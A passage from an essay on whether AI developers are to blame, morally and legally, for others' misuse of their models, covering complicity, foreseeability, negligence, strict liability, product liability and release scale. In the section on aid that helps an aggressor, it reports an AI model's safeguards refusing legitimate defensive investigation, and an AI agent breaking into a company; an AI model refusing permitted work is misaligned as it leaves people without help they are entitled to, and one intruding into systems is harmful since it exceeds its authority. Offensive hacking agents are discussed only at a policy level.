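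These arguments show that someone else's free choice does not reduce responsibility merely because it comes between an act and the harm, but not that the developer is as responsible as the informer. The informer knew who would suffer, and the ten people at the fire wanted it to grow, whereas the developer has only a general expectation that someone will misuse the tutor.

### How the misuser wrongs the developer

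Most people will still feel that the man who attacked the hospital did something worse than the developer did. Bazargan-Forward offers a reason that does not excuse the developer. In one example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a ride, damaging property. The worker should have known this might happen, so he may owe the property's owners compensation. But he owes it only because the vandal chose to take the bulldozer. Bazargan-Forward concludes that the vandal has wronged the worker as well as the owners, because she used his mistake for a purpose he rejects and made him accountable for the result.

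The worker has no similar power over the vandal, because he can give her an opportunity but cannot make her take it. Bazargan-Forward imagines him watching on a security camera as she approaches the bulldozer, knowing that her next decision will determine whether he has contributed to a theft. If he had forgotten to lock the brake and a storm had pushed the bulldozer into a building, he might owe just as much, but nobody would have wronged him.

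In the same way, the man who used the tutor to write ransomware wrongs the developer as well as the patients. This adds to what he must answer for without reducing whatever blame the developer bears. But a developer may have no right to complain about being wronged. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a man discards his gun collection by throwing the guns from his car in a high-crime area, and someone picks one up and commits a murder. The murderer has wronged the guns' owner too, but the owner would be hypocritical to complain after showing so little concern for anyone's safety. The same would be true of a developer that released a dangerous model without testing it.

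Bazargan-Forward's argument cannot show that releasing the tutor was wrong, because it starts from cases where the first person has already acted wrongly by creating a risk. The worker did this, but whether the developer did is disputed. Bazargan-Forward also leaves open whether the worker's conduct is less bad because someone else had to act before any harm occurred.

### Foreseeable uses of AI models

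Whether a developer is to blame for misuse depends largely on what it could have known. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) apply this idea to models that companies build for civilians and that armies, militias or terrorists then use in conflicts. They argue that developers are responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. But if a villain has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you would not be to blame for a death you caused this way, because you could not have foreseen it.

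Trusilo and Danks think the military use of civilian AI is clearly more like the rock. They cite a Palantir battlefield assistant that used a tuned version of an open model from EleutherAI, although they found no evidence that the model's makers had designed it for war. They also describe researchers at a drug company who used their own model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. They expect civilian models to help with fighting, with support such as intelligence and logistics, and with hostile acts short of war such as disinformation. They expect these uses to blur the legal line between civilian and military targets.

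On their account, a developer starts out with some responsibility for these uses and can reduce it, perhaps to nothing, by taking precautions. They propose three:

- **Testing what the model adds.** Panels of non-experts and of experts use the model, for example college students and experienced military commanders, and the developer compares how well they plan an operation. This shows how far the model helps people who lack training.
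- **Hidden marks in the weights and the outputs.** These would let investigators trace a harmful system or text back to the original model. Trusilo and Danks knew of no marks of this kind in weights, but saw no obvious technical barrier to them.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** Developers watch for uses connected with conflict and report them through a channel that governments would set up.

These precautions would protect people to different degrees. Testing prevents harm only if the developer changes or withholds a model that does badly. A hidden mark may help investigators, but only after an attack has harmed people. A developer cannot monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Some of the uses that Trusilo and Danks call foreseeable are not misuse. Ukraine used facial recognition software to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators, and a developer might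 think it was right to help. A critic who blames a developer has to show that the developer could have foreseen wrongful uses, not just military ones.

Misuse is harder to foresee when a tool can change after its release. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) considers programs that use a language model to break into computer systems. Security testers use these programs to find weaknesses before criminals do. The person who builds such a program often does not build the model inside it, and users can replace that model with another.

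Happe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, which concerns harms that arise from many people's acts, each of which may be neither good nor bad in itself. The theory assigns full responsibility to everyone who causally contributed to the outcome, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to make an exception. Under this theory, the user, the maker of the program and the maker of the model could all be fully responsible for the same break-in.

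*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) warns that companies and institutions may try to avoid moral and legal sanctions by hiding behind the complexity of AI systems. That would be harder if everyone who contributed to a harm were responsible by default. But Floridi called his paper *Faultless Responsibility*, and responsibility without fault is not blame. It may justify making everyone in the chain help prevent or repair the harm, but it does not show that anyone was culpable.

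Happe and colleagues therefore ask whether the maker of a tool can foresee and prevent enough harm to deserve blame. They imagine someone who builds a hacking program with the best available safeguards against attacking the wrong systems. Later, a user replaces its model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They conclude that the maker still contributed to the harm, but there is much less reason to blame him.

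This is persuasive because they stipulate that nobody could have anticipated the problem. Real makers of such tools may find that harder to claim. Happe and colleagues report that one hacking program succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with models from a generation that appeared around November 2025. Anyone who releases a similar program now can expect users to run it with stronger models, even if the maker cannot predict how one will defeat a particular safeguard. A careful maker would at least consider what the program might do with a much better model than today's.

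### Four excuses

In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin, Green and Welie examined how AI developers explain their own responsibility. They found evidence that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions require, but often lack colleagues to discuss ethical choices with. According to Devdiscourse's news summary of the study, *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame* (2025), the researchers also identified four common excuses: intention, ignorance, compulsion and inevitability.

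A developer might argue that he is responsible only for the uses he intended. Griffin and colleagues reply that someone who foresees misuse must at least design against it. Their claim is plausible, and it follows even from the doctrine of double effect if one accepts Walzer's addition to it. But it does not show that a developer who has designed against misuse is to blame for the misuse that still occurs.

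Ignorance is a better excuse, but how much it excuses depends on the kind. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) follows the philosopher Rik Peels, who distinguishes people who hold a false belief about their obligations, people who have never considered the matter, and people who have considered it and reached no conclusion. The first two groups can be fully excused, but the third is still partly to blame. So a developer that considered whether it ought to test the tutor for dangerous uses, could not decide, and released it untested would have at most a partial excuse. Not every developer that never considered the matter should be excused, since some will have avoided it on purpose. Griffin and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to anticipate misuse, because they select and refine the data.

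Compulsion may excuse an engineer whose manager orders her to finish the model by Friday. Griffin and colleagues point out that engineers often still have discretion over things like how a model performs, and some engineers in the studies they reviewed deliberately wrote poor code when asked to build something unethical. An engineer who has no such discretion and would lose her livelihood by refusing deserves much less blame than the executive who gave the order, and her excuse doesn't reduce the executive's blame.

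Griffin and colleagues answer the last excuse, that some harm is an inevitable part of progress, by arguing that people who expect harm have all the more reason to reduce it. A city that knows some drivers will crash still puts up barriers on dangerous bends. The excuse has some merit if it means only that no precaution would have prevented this particular harm, but a developer has to show that separately for each kind of misuse.

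### Aid that helps an aggressor

Someone can foresee a wrong and contribute to it without being blameworthy. Suppose an aid worker brings food to a refugee camp, knowing that a militia will take a tenth of it to feed the men who raid nearby villages. If she stays away, thousands of refugees will starve. Most people would think she was right to go, even though she foresaw the raids and her food helped the militia carry them out.

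The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein uses the phrase "spattered hands" for the position of aid organisations that contribute to injustices committed mainly by others. If an aid worker is right to deliver food even though a militia takes a share of it and raids villages, she seems blameless. She has done nothing she ought not to have done, so it would be unfair to resent her. But Rubenstein's phrase still applies to her, because the food has left the villagers worse off. She therefore has a reason to bargain with the militia for a smaller share, or to help the villages too. A person with no connection to the raids would not have that reason.

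Now suppose there is a second road to the camp, slightly longer, which the militia does not control. If the worker takes the first road anyway to save an hour, the refugees' hunger still justifies bringing food but not her choice of road, because she could have fed them without feeding the militia. A developer can make the same mistake. The tutor's benefits to students and nurses may justify releasing it, but if a version with better safeguards would have helped them just as much, their needs do not justify releasing the one with weaker safeguards.

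A safeguard that stops some attackers can also hinder their victims, and a developer may reasonably count that as a reason against using it. Happe and colleagues report that after an OpenAI agent broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use an Anthropic model to investigate. The model's safeguards blocked the work even though it was defensive, and the company turned to an open-weight model.

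### When a developer shares the blame

A defensible version of the second view therefore has to say more than that the developer foresaw misuse. A developer shares the blame for a misuse of its model if all of the following are true:

1. **Foresight.** It expected that kind of misuse, or would have expected it if it had taken reasonable care to find out.
2. **A real contribution.** Its release made the harm more likely or more serious, and did not merely come earlier in the same series of events.
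3. **An available alternative.** It could have done something else that would have reduced the risk, such as adding a safeguard, limiting access or not releasing the model.
4. **No sufficient justification.** The reasons for releasing the model as it did were not good enough to justify the harm it could expect.

The maker of the hacking program in Happe and colleagues' thought experiment fails the first condition, and the aid worker with only one road fails the fourth. Kadish's employee meets every condition if he could have sent someone more honest for his papers. A developer can meet the conditions without wanting the harm or knowing who will cause it, but a developer that does not want the harm is normally less to blame than the person who chose it.

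The first condition will often be the easiest to establish for a widely used model, since its developer should expect some people to misuse it. The fourth is much harder to establish. If two developers release equally capable tutors and expect the same attacks on hospitals, but one spent months testing safeguards and the other spent an afternoon, only the second seems clearly to blame.

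## The view that blame depends on how careful the release was

The third view is that a developer who foresees misuse and contributes to it is to blame only if it took less care than the danger called for. The developer that spent months on safeguards and the one that spent an afternoon released equally capable tutors and expected the same attacks, so on this view any difference in blame between them depends on the difference in care. The most developed test of how much care is enough comes from the law of negligence.

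### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Suppose the hospital sues the tutor's developer for negligence. It has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates people for harm of that kind.

In the United States, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Judges make exceptions where they think lawsuits would do too much damage to ordinary business, and have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But a crime that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm does not automatically create an exception. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which the Florida Supreme Court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The *Restatement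 of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives a similar general rule that if the chance of a crime is what made someone's conduct careless, the crime does not excuse him, whereas under Gewirth's principle it would.

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonably careful person would in its position. It cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors are no more careful. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that because American courts look for reasonable practice and not just common practice, voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST may already carry some legal weight.

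Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The hospital must show that the developer's carelessness made a difference, not only that the attacker used the tutor. If the developer skipped a test, the hospital has to show that the test would have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have changed or withheld the tutor, and that this would have stopped the attack. The hospital must also have suffered a kind of harm that the law recognizes. Patients with physical injuries have a clearer claim than a hospital that only lost income.

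### Learned Hand's formula

Hand gave the best-known account of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is a breach when

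B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution makes an accident less likely without ruling it out, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability. Hand concluded that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose the tutor's developer could add a filter that blocks questions about how ransomware encrypts files. Without the filter, there is a 2% chance each year that someone will use the tutor to attack a hospital and do $50 million of damage. With it, the chance is 0.5%. On average, the filter therefore prevents

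(2% − 0.5%) × $50 million = $750,000

of damage a year. If it costs $300,000 a year to run and has no other drawbacks, a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

But the filter also turns away people who want to learn how to defend a network. Some of them would have gone on to work for small clinics, which have never paid the developer anything. Suppose that without these people's skills, the clinics would lose an extra $600,000 a year to attacks. If B includes that loss, it rises to $900,000, which is more than the $750,000 the filter saves, and the developer may leave the filter out even though the risk to the hospital is the same.

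A real developer would seldom have figures like these, because nobody can count how often people have misused a model that has not been released. Juries rarely use the formula. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is more useful as a reminder of what to compare than as a method of calculation.

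### Benefits a developer cannot charge for

Losses like the clinics' are central to Ramakrishnan's defence of a negligence standard. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns to break into databases and steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a model makes it much easier to send e-mails in bulk, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to far more computers than he could have reached before. Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that either developer should have to pay simply because its model made the crime possible, as a general rule of strict liability would require.

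He gives two reasons for rejecting such a rule. The first is that a developer of general-purpose models cannot foresee all the ways people will misuse or alter them, which also makes the risks hard to insure. A company that makes software for self-driving cars has far fewer possibilities to consider. For a similar reason, courts have refused to hold makers of parts strictly liable when another company builds a sound part into a defective product.

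The second reason is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm, but the developer cannot collect payment for all the good. In the filter example, the developer would spend $300,000 on the filter because it could expect to avoid $750,000 in damages, although people as a whole would be $150,000 a year worse off.

Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to distort many small decisions, such as whether a model should answer questions about safe doses of common medicines. A few people who ask use the answers to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay in every such case would train its model to say too little. If it had to pay only when answering was unjustified, it would have reason to train the model to answer about as often as it should.

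Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, proposes solving this problem with government grants, tax credits or prizes for developers whose work benefits people who do not pay for it (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular answers. Whatever the subsidy's size, leaving out the filter would still cost the tutor's developer $450,000 a year more than installing it. The government would have to reward the developer for answering those particular questions, and it is unlikely to know enough to do that well.

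Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to free developers from all liability for misuse, a position he attributes to some people in the industry. But he leaves open how much liability they should have. He admits that negligence suits could also discourage useful releases, since courts make mistakes and a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins. He suggests that judges might have to dismiss many weak claims early, for example by ruling that the developer had no duty. So his argument shows that judges in a negligence case can reach a sensible answer about the e-mail tool, though they may not.

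### Paying however careful one was

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. If rubble from a blast hits a passer-by, whoever set off the dynamite has to pay, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American law applies this rule, called strict liability, to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that can put others at great risk even when done carefully. Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way. Renee Henson, another legal scholar, defended strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI models in 2024. According to *Some underrated reasons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Legal Priorities Project recommended it to the US Senate for attacks on critical infrastructure and for malicious use of published weights.

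One advantage of strict liability is that victims do not have to prove carelessness. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his research, criticises current law for requiring provable negligence and for limiting punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation meant to punish and deter. The tutor's developer knows which tests it ran, while the hospital has to find out through a long and costly lawsuit. Strict liability would also give the developer reason to adopt any precaution that cost it less than the harm it prevented, including precautions unknown to the courts.

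Strict liability also makes the developer pay for harm that remains after reasonable precautions. Even with the filter, there is a 0.5% chance of an attack each year, so the expected damage is $250,000 a year. Under negligence, a hospital would bear that loss. Suppose the developer earns $200,000 a year from the tutor after paying for the filter. It would keep selling the tutor under negligence, but would withdraw it under strict liability because it would expect to lose $50,000 a year.

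Economists describe this as the difference between controlling how carefully people do something and controlling how much of it they do. Their usual example is a careful driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. Each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. If he had to pay for every accident however carefully he drove, he would take the longer route only when the scenery was worth the risk to him.

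In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that negligence law is unsuitable for advanced AI because some harm comes from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases, a court cannot name any precaution that the developer should have taken. The developer could have avoided the harm only by not releasing the model, and Weil thinks negligence law does not cover the decision to release.

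Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find a developer negligent for releasing a model at all. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play without substantial risk. In 2014, a Pennsylvania court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Judges tolerate a driver's choice to take the scenic route because social norms permit it, but no such norm permits a company to release a dangerous model on the grounds that it cannot predict what the model will do. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer tried that defence, and the developers all say that they took reasonable precautions.

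This is a good answer to Weil's legal claim, but part of the economic argument still holds. Under negligence law, a court can make a developer pay for an unreasonable release, but not for the harm that a reasonable one still causes. It may seem unfair that hospitals bear that harm while the developer keeps the profits. But if the tutor brings more than $50,000 a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for them, society as a whole loses when the developer withdraws it.

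The comparison with dynamite is also weaker for misuse than for accidents. American courts generally impose strict liability on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. They reason that selling a gun is not itself dangerous, although misusing one is. Weil seems to recognise a difference too. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Liability for AI Harms*, describes him as treating deliberate misuse quite differently from other harm to third parties.

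Supporters of strict liability can limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. The maker of the e-mail tool would then not be strictly liable. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is extremely dangerous, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code is less so, and one that can find flaws only in simple code is less dangerous still. To decide where strict liability starts, a court would have to ask how much risk each ability creates and what could justify releasing it, as it would in a negligence case. He adds that once many models have powerful hacking abilities, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that ignored this would become harder to justify.

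### Harm that no developer could pay for

Strict liability encourages care only up to the amount a developer can lose. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion that can choose between three sets of safety measures for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns below give his figures, and the other two follow from them if the company cannot lose more than it is worth.

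| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive measures are by far the best for society, but under strict liability the company does best with the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the company more reason to be careful, because it may owe nothing even after a disaster if it has taken enough care. If a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable, the company could spend $50 million on them and escape liability, rather than lose an expected $60 million with the basic ones.

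A court that applied Hand's formula, though, would require the comprehensive measures, because moving to them from the advanced measures costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. The company would then rather be negligent, at an expected cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million to be safe from lawsuits. A negligence rule therefore works somewhat better than strict liability in this example, but only if courts require less care than they should. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that the prospect of lawsuits cannot make developers careful enough about harm on this scale. It could even make them less careful, since a company that expects to lose everything in court may gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

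Weil proposes that when a model does harm its developer can afford to pay for, but the same failing might have led to something far worse, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk by Weil lists this proposal alongside strict liability and a requirement to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The plan depends on there being smaller accidents with the same causes as the large ones. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might work hard to prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings while doing little to prevent the catastrophe itself.

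### Reasons not to look for danger

Suppose the tutor's developer is considering testing how much the tutor helps people write ransomware. If the test finds a serious problem, the hospital's lawyers may later use the results to argue that the tutor contributed to the attack. They may also use them to show that the developer knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. A careful record of testing can also help a developer in court, but a company that cares only about money might prefer not to run the test.

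Makers of chemicals and cars are also tempted to avoid learning about their products' dangers, but regulators can require them to test those products and report what they find. Ramakrishnan observes that AI developers face no comparable system, although the public depends heavily on them to discover the risks of new models. Strict liability would not remove the temptation, because proof that a developer knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and might lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering.

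A developer that hosts the tutor may have logs showing that the attacker used it, but after an open-weight release the hospital may never learn which model he used. A developer can therefore reduce its chance of having to pay damages by choosing a release it cannot supervise. Strict liability gives it no legal reason to avoid doing this, but negligence does, because a court may decide that choosing the riskier release without a good reason was itself a breach.

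Ramakrishnan calls relying on liability alone to govern advanced AI "in certain respects perverse." He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, and he wants independent experts or officials to check their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

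### Defective products and free models

Product liability is a separate branch of law under which a company that sells or distributes a defective product may have to pay for the harm the product causes. Some of its rules resemble those of negligence, while others let the victim recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

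The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the boy's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. She was deciding whether the suit could proceed, so she had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

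The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People injured by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was at fault, and the maker does not owe less because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. But victims must still show a defect, and an AI tutor that answers a criminal's questions accurately may not have one. The directive covers only harm to natural persons, so the patients might have a claim but the hospital would not.

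The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, so it would not cover a researcher who publishes a small model as a hobby. If a company later builds that model into something it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, can be liable for the model's defects. The directive can still apply to a model released without charge, because supplying software in return for personal data, for example, can count as commercial activity.

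Ramakrishnan finds a similar gap in American law. Product liability covers commercial sale and distribution, so a developer that publishes weights for no commercial reason is almost certainly outside it. If a company publishes weights to strengthen the rest of its business, a court might count this as commercial distribution. If thieves steal the weights, the developer has not distributed them at all. Negligence could apply in all these cases, because the duty to take reasonable care does not depend on a sale. Ramakrishnan is less sure what should happen when a developer installs safeguards and someone else removes them. He worries that letting victims sue in such cases might make open-weight release too expensive.

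Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the public benefits of a free model do not remove the usual reasons for requiring care. Developers who give models away sometimes argue that their generosity should protect them, which Choi compares to the discredited doctrine that charities are immune from lawsuits. A charity that runs a soup kitchen still has to keep rat poison out of the soup. The benefits of a free model can, however, affect how much care is reasonable, as the clinics' losses did in the example of the filter.

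Product liability is also poorly suited to misuse because it was developed to protect consumers. Ramakrishnan describes a case in which a bombing victim sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb. The court dismissed the claim partly because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect, though a farmer's expectations had little relevance to someone hurt by a bomb. The man who used the tutor to write ransomware likewise got what he wanted from it, and a court that considered only users' expectations might find no defect.

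### Legal care and moral blame

Hand's formula is useful for judging blame because it weighs each precaution separately, just as the aid worker's choice of road needed its own justification. But a developer can fail the legal standard without deserving much blame, or meet it and still be culpable.

Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant was not capable of it. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man liable after his badly built haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he should not suffer for lacking the highest order of intelligence. A small team of inexperienced programmers might similarly miss a danger that an expert would have seen. If they did their best and had no reason to think they needed help, they would deserve little blame, although they might have to pay damages. A large AI company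 can rarely use this excuse, because it can afford to hire experts.

Some limits on liability also exist for practical reasons, not because the people they protect are blameless. Judges worry about the effects on ordinary trade, so they do not require car dealers to check licences. A dealer who suspects that a customer cannot drive, and sells him a car anyway, still does something wrong.

The formula ignores who bears the burden, which can matter morally. Suppose the developer alone would pay the filter's $900,000 annual cost. The total burden is the same as when the clinics bore most of it, so under the formula the developer may still leave the filter out. But it would then be saving its own money by exposing patients to a risk, and those patients may never have used the tutor. Protecting the clinics seems a much better reason for taking that risk than protecting the developer's profits.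 Ramakrishnan draws a similar distinction. He is willing to deny some victims compensation when paying them would deprive other people of valuable tools, but he thinks it may be wrong to burden people who have good claims with extra legal costs just so the public can learn more from their lawsuits.

Blame also depends on why a developer was careless. Suppose two developers each leave out the filter when it would have cost only $300,000. One didn't think of it, while the other left it out because it decided that hospitals could rarely trace an attack back to the tutor. If the same attack follows, both owe the same compensation, but the second developer is much more to blame. Courts can recognise the difference by awarding punitive damages for reckless indifference, provided the victims can find out what the developer was thinking.

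A developer that avoids testing is more to blame than one that tests thoroughly, discovers a moderate risk, installs the best filter it can build and publishes the results. Yet the developer that avoided testing may escape liability because nobody can prove what it would have found. The one that tested is more likely to end up in court, since its published results give any future plaintiff the evidence for a lawsuit.

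## Giving to one known person and releasing to millions

Even a careful developer does not know most of the people who use its models. Suppose a programmer builds an AI tutor for a friend's daughter who is training to be a nurse. He has known her all her life and has no reason to think she would harm anyone. If he later puts the same tutor on a website and 100 million people use it, he can be almost certain that a few of them will harm someone. Most people would call the gift innocent, but many would have doubts about the website, even though he means well in both cases.

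### How small risks add up

Suppose, to take invented figures, that one person in ten million would use the tutor to attack a hospital. If the programmer gives it to a single stranger, the chance of an attack is 0.00001%. If he gives it to N people, each with a probability p of misusing it, he should expect N × p misusers. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 100 million users, the expected number of misusers is 10 and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. An attack becomes more likely than not at about seven million users.

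The formula assumes that people decide independently. If misusers always work in gangs of ten, 100 million users will still include ten misusers on average, but that is an average of only one gang, and the chance that there is any gang falls to about 63%. The expected number of misusers is therefore a better guide to the danger than the probability that there will be at least one.

Benefits add up in the same way. Suppose each user gains $5 from the tutor and each misuser does $20 million of damage. Giving the tutor to one stranger brings $5 of benefit and an expected $2 of harm, while the full release brings $500 million of benefit and $200 million of harm. If the gift is worth the risk, the release seems to be worth it too, unless the programmer could have made the tutor safer.

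The programmer probably could have prevented some of the attacks, and this is where scale matters most. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million to build and prevents half of the attacks. If he gives the tutor to one stranger, the safeguard would prevent $1 of damage on average, so nobody would expect him to build it. If he releases the tutor to 100 million people, the same safeguard would prevent $100 million of damage. He may therefore have done nothing wrong when he gave away an unprotected tutor, yet be at fault for putting it online unchanged.

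### Knowing that someone will do harm

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguished individualized knowledge, which is awareness that one's act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, which is awareness that a large activity will very probably harm somebody. A company that builds a skyscraper can be almost sure that some worker will get hurt, but if it takes proper care, the law does not usually regard it as even negligent. A foreman who sends a particular worker onto a beam he knows will give way, however, is close to a murderer.

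Simons defended the law's distinction, arguing that concentrating a high risk on one person is much harder to justify than spreading low risks over many. He also denied that a series of justified acts becomes more culpable merely because the expected injuries add up. A bus company that runs a thousand safe services a day will eventually injure someone, but it is hard to see why it should be more to blame than one that runs ten equally safe services.

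This is a good reason not to treat the tutor's developer as if it had knowingly attacked a hospital, but it is not a reason to ignore the total. A bus company with a thousand services can afford a better brake inspection than one with ten, and passengers can reasonably expect it to have one. Likewise, the developer can afford the $1 million safeguard and can reasonably be expected to pay for it.

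Simons was mainly concerned with whether the victim is known, but a developer also doesn't know who will do the harm. Suppose the programmer has another friend, Martin, who has just lost his job at the hospital and talks about revenge. The programmer thinks there is a 5% chance that Martin would use the tutor to attack the hospital. Giving Martin a copy adds 0.05 expected attacks, while releasing it on the website adds 10, 200 times as many. Yet most people would think worse of the programmer for giving the tutor to Martin than for putting it on the website.

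The reason seems to be that Martin is about 500,000 times as likely to misuse it as an average user. His copy brings $5 of benefit and an expected $1 million of harm. The programmer can also refuse Martin without depriving anyone else, whereas taking down the website to stop ten unknown attackers would mean turning away 99,999,990 other people.

Suppose instead that the programmer teaches a class of twenty, and the police tell him that one of the students is planning to attack the hospital, but they don't know which one. As far as he can tell, each student is as dangerous as Martin. Giving the tutor to the whole class would be at least as bad as giving it to Martin, even though he suspects nobody in particular. This suggests that giving out a tool when it is nearly certain that some unknown person will misuse it can be as culpable as giving it to a known suspect, but only if the risk per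 person who benefits is similarly high, and in an ordinary release it is far lower.

### Patients who cannot be named in advance

The philosopher Johann Frick offers another reason for treating unknown victims differently. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), he defends a version of contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and in Frick's version they must base the objection on their prospects before the outcome is known.

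He imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children would die if everyone had the second vaccine, but each child might reasonably prefer it, since the risk is small and a healthy leg matters a great deal. If doctors already knew which thousand children the second vaccine would fail to protect, those children could object that it gave them no chance of survival.

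A patient might accept the tutor on similar grounds. She has a tiny chance of being in the hospital when someone attacks it, and a better chance of being looked after by a nurse who learnt immunology from the tutor. The argument is weaker for a patient in a town where nobody uses the tutor, because she bears some risk and gets nothing in return. The developer would have to tell her that the risk was very small and that other people would lose much more without the tutor. That may be true, but it is less comforting.

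Critics of Frick's approach reply that a thousand children die whether or not anyone can name them beforehand, and that their complaints should count at full strength. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* rejects Frick's way of assessing objections but still finds a reason to favour identified victims. It argues that we have to justify our acts to actual people, so the standpoint of someone we know to exist takes priority over one that may belong to nobody. This argument helps the programmer who gives the tutor to one stranger, because there will almost certainly be no victim. It helps a developer with 100 million users much less, because the developer can be nearly sure that there will be victims, even though it cannot say who.

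### Locks, burdens and keeping hold

Adding a safeguard to a gift can also imply distrust, as it would if the programmer gave his friend's daughter a tutor that wouldn't discuss encryption until she proved who she was. When a website asks everyone for proof, nobody has reason to feel accused, just as passengers don't when an airport searches every bag. A giver can therefore sometimes leave out a safeguard for the sake of a friendship, but a developer releasing a model to the public can't give that reason.

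A restriction on a product burdens every honest user. If a check takes each user one minute a month, 100 million users lose about 190 years every month. Someone giving to one known person can also make exceptions that a general rule does not allow. If he knows that she is studying to be a nurse, he has no need to wonder why she asks about viruses.

The biggest practical difference is that a developer that hosts a model keeps control of it after release. A gift belongs to the person who receives it, so the programmer should not read the daughter's conversations or take the tutor back when she annoys him. The developer supplies the tutor again each time the model answers a question, so it can stop, and it may learn things about a user that it did not know when it first gave them access.

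### Negligent entrustment

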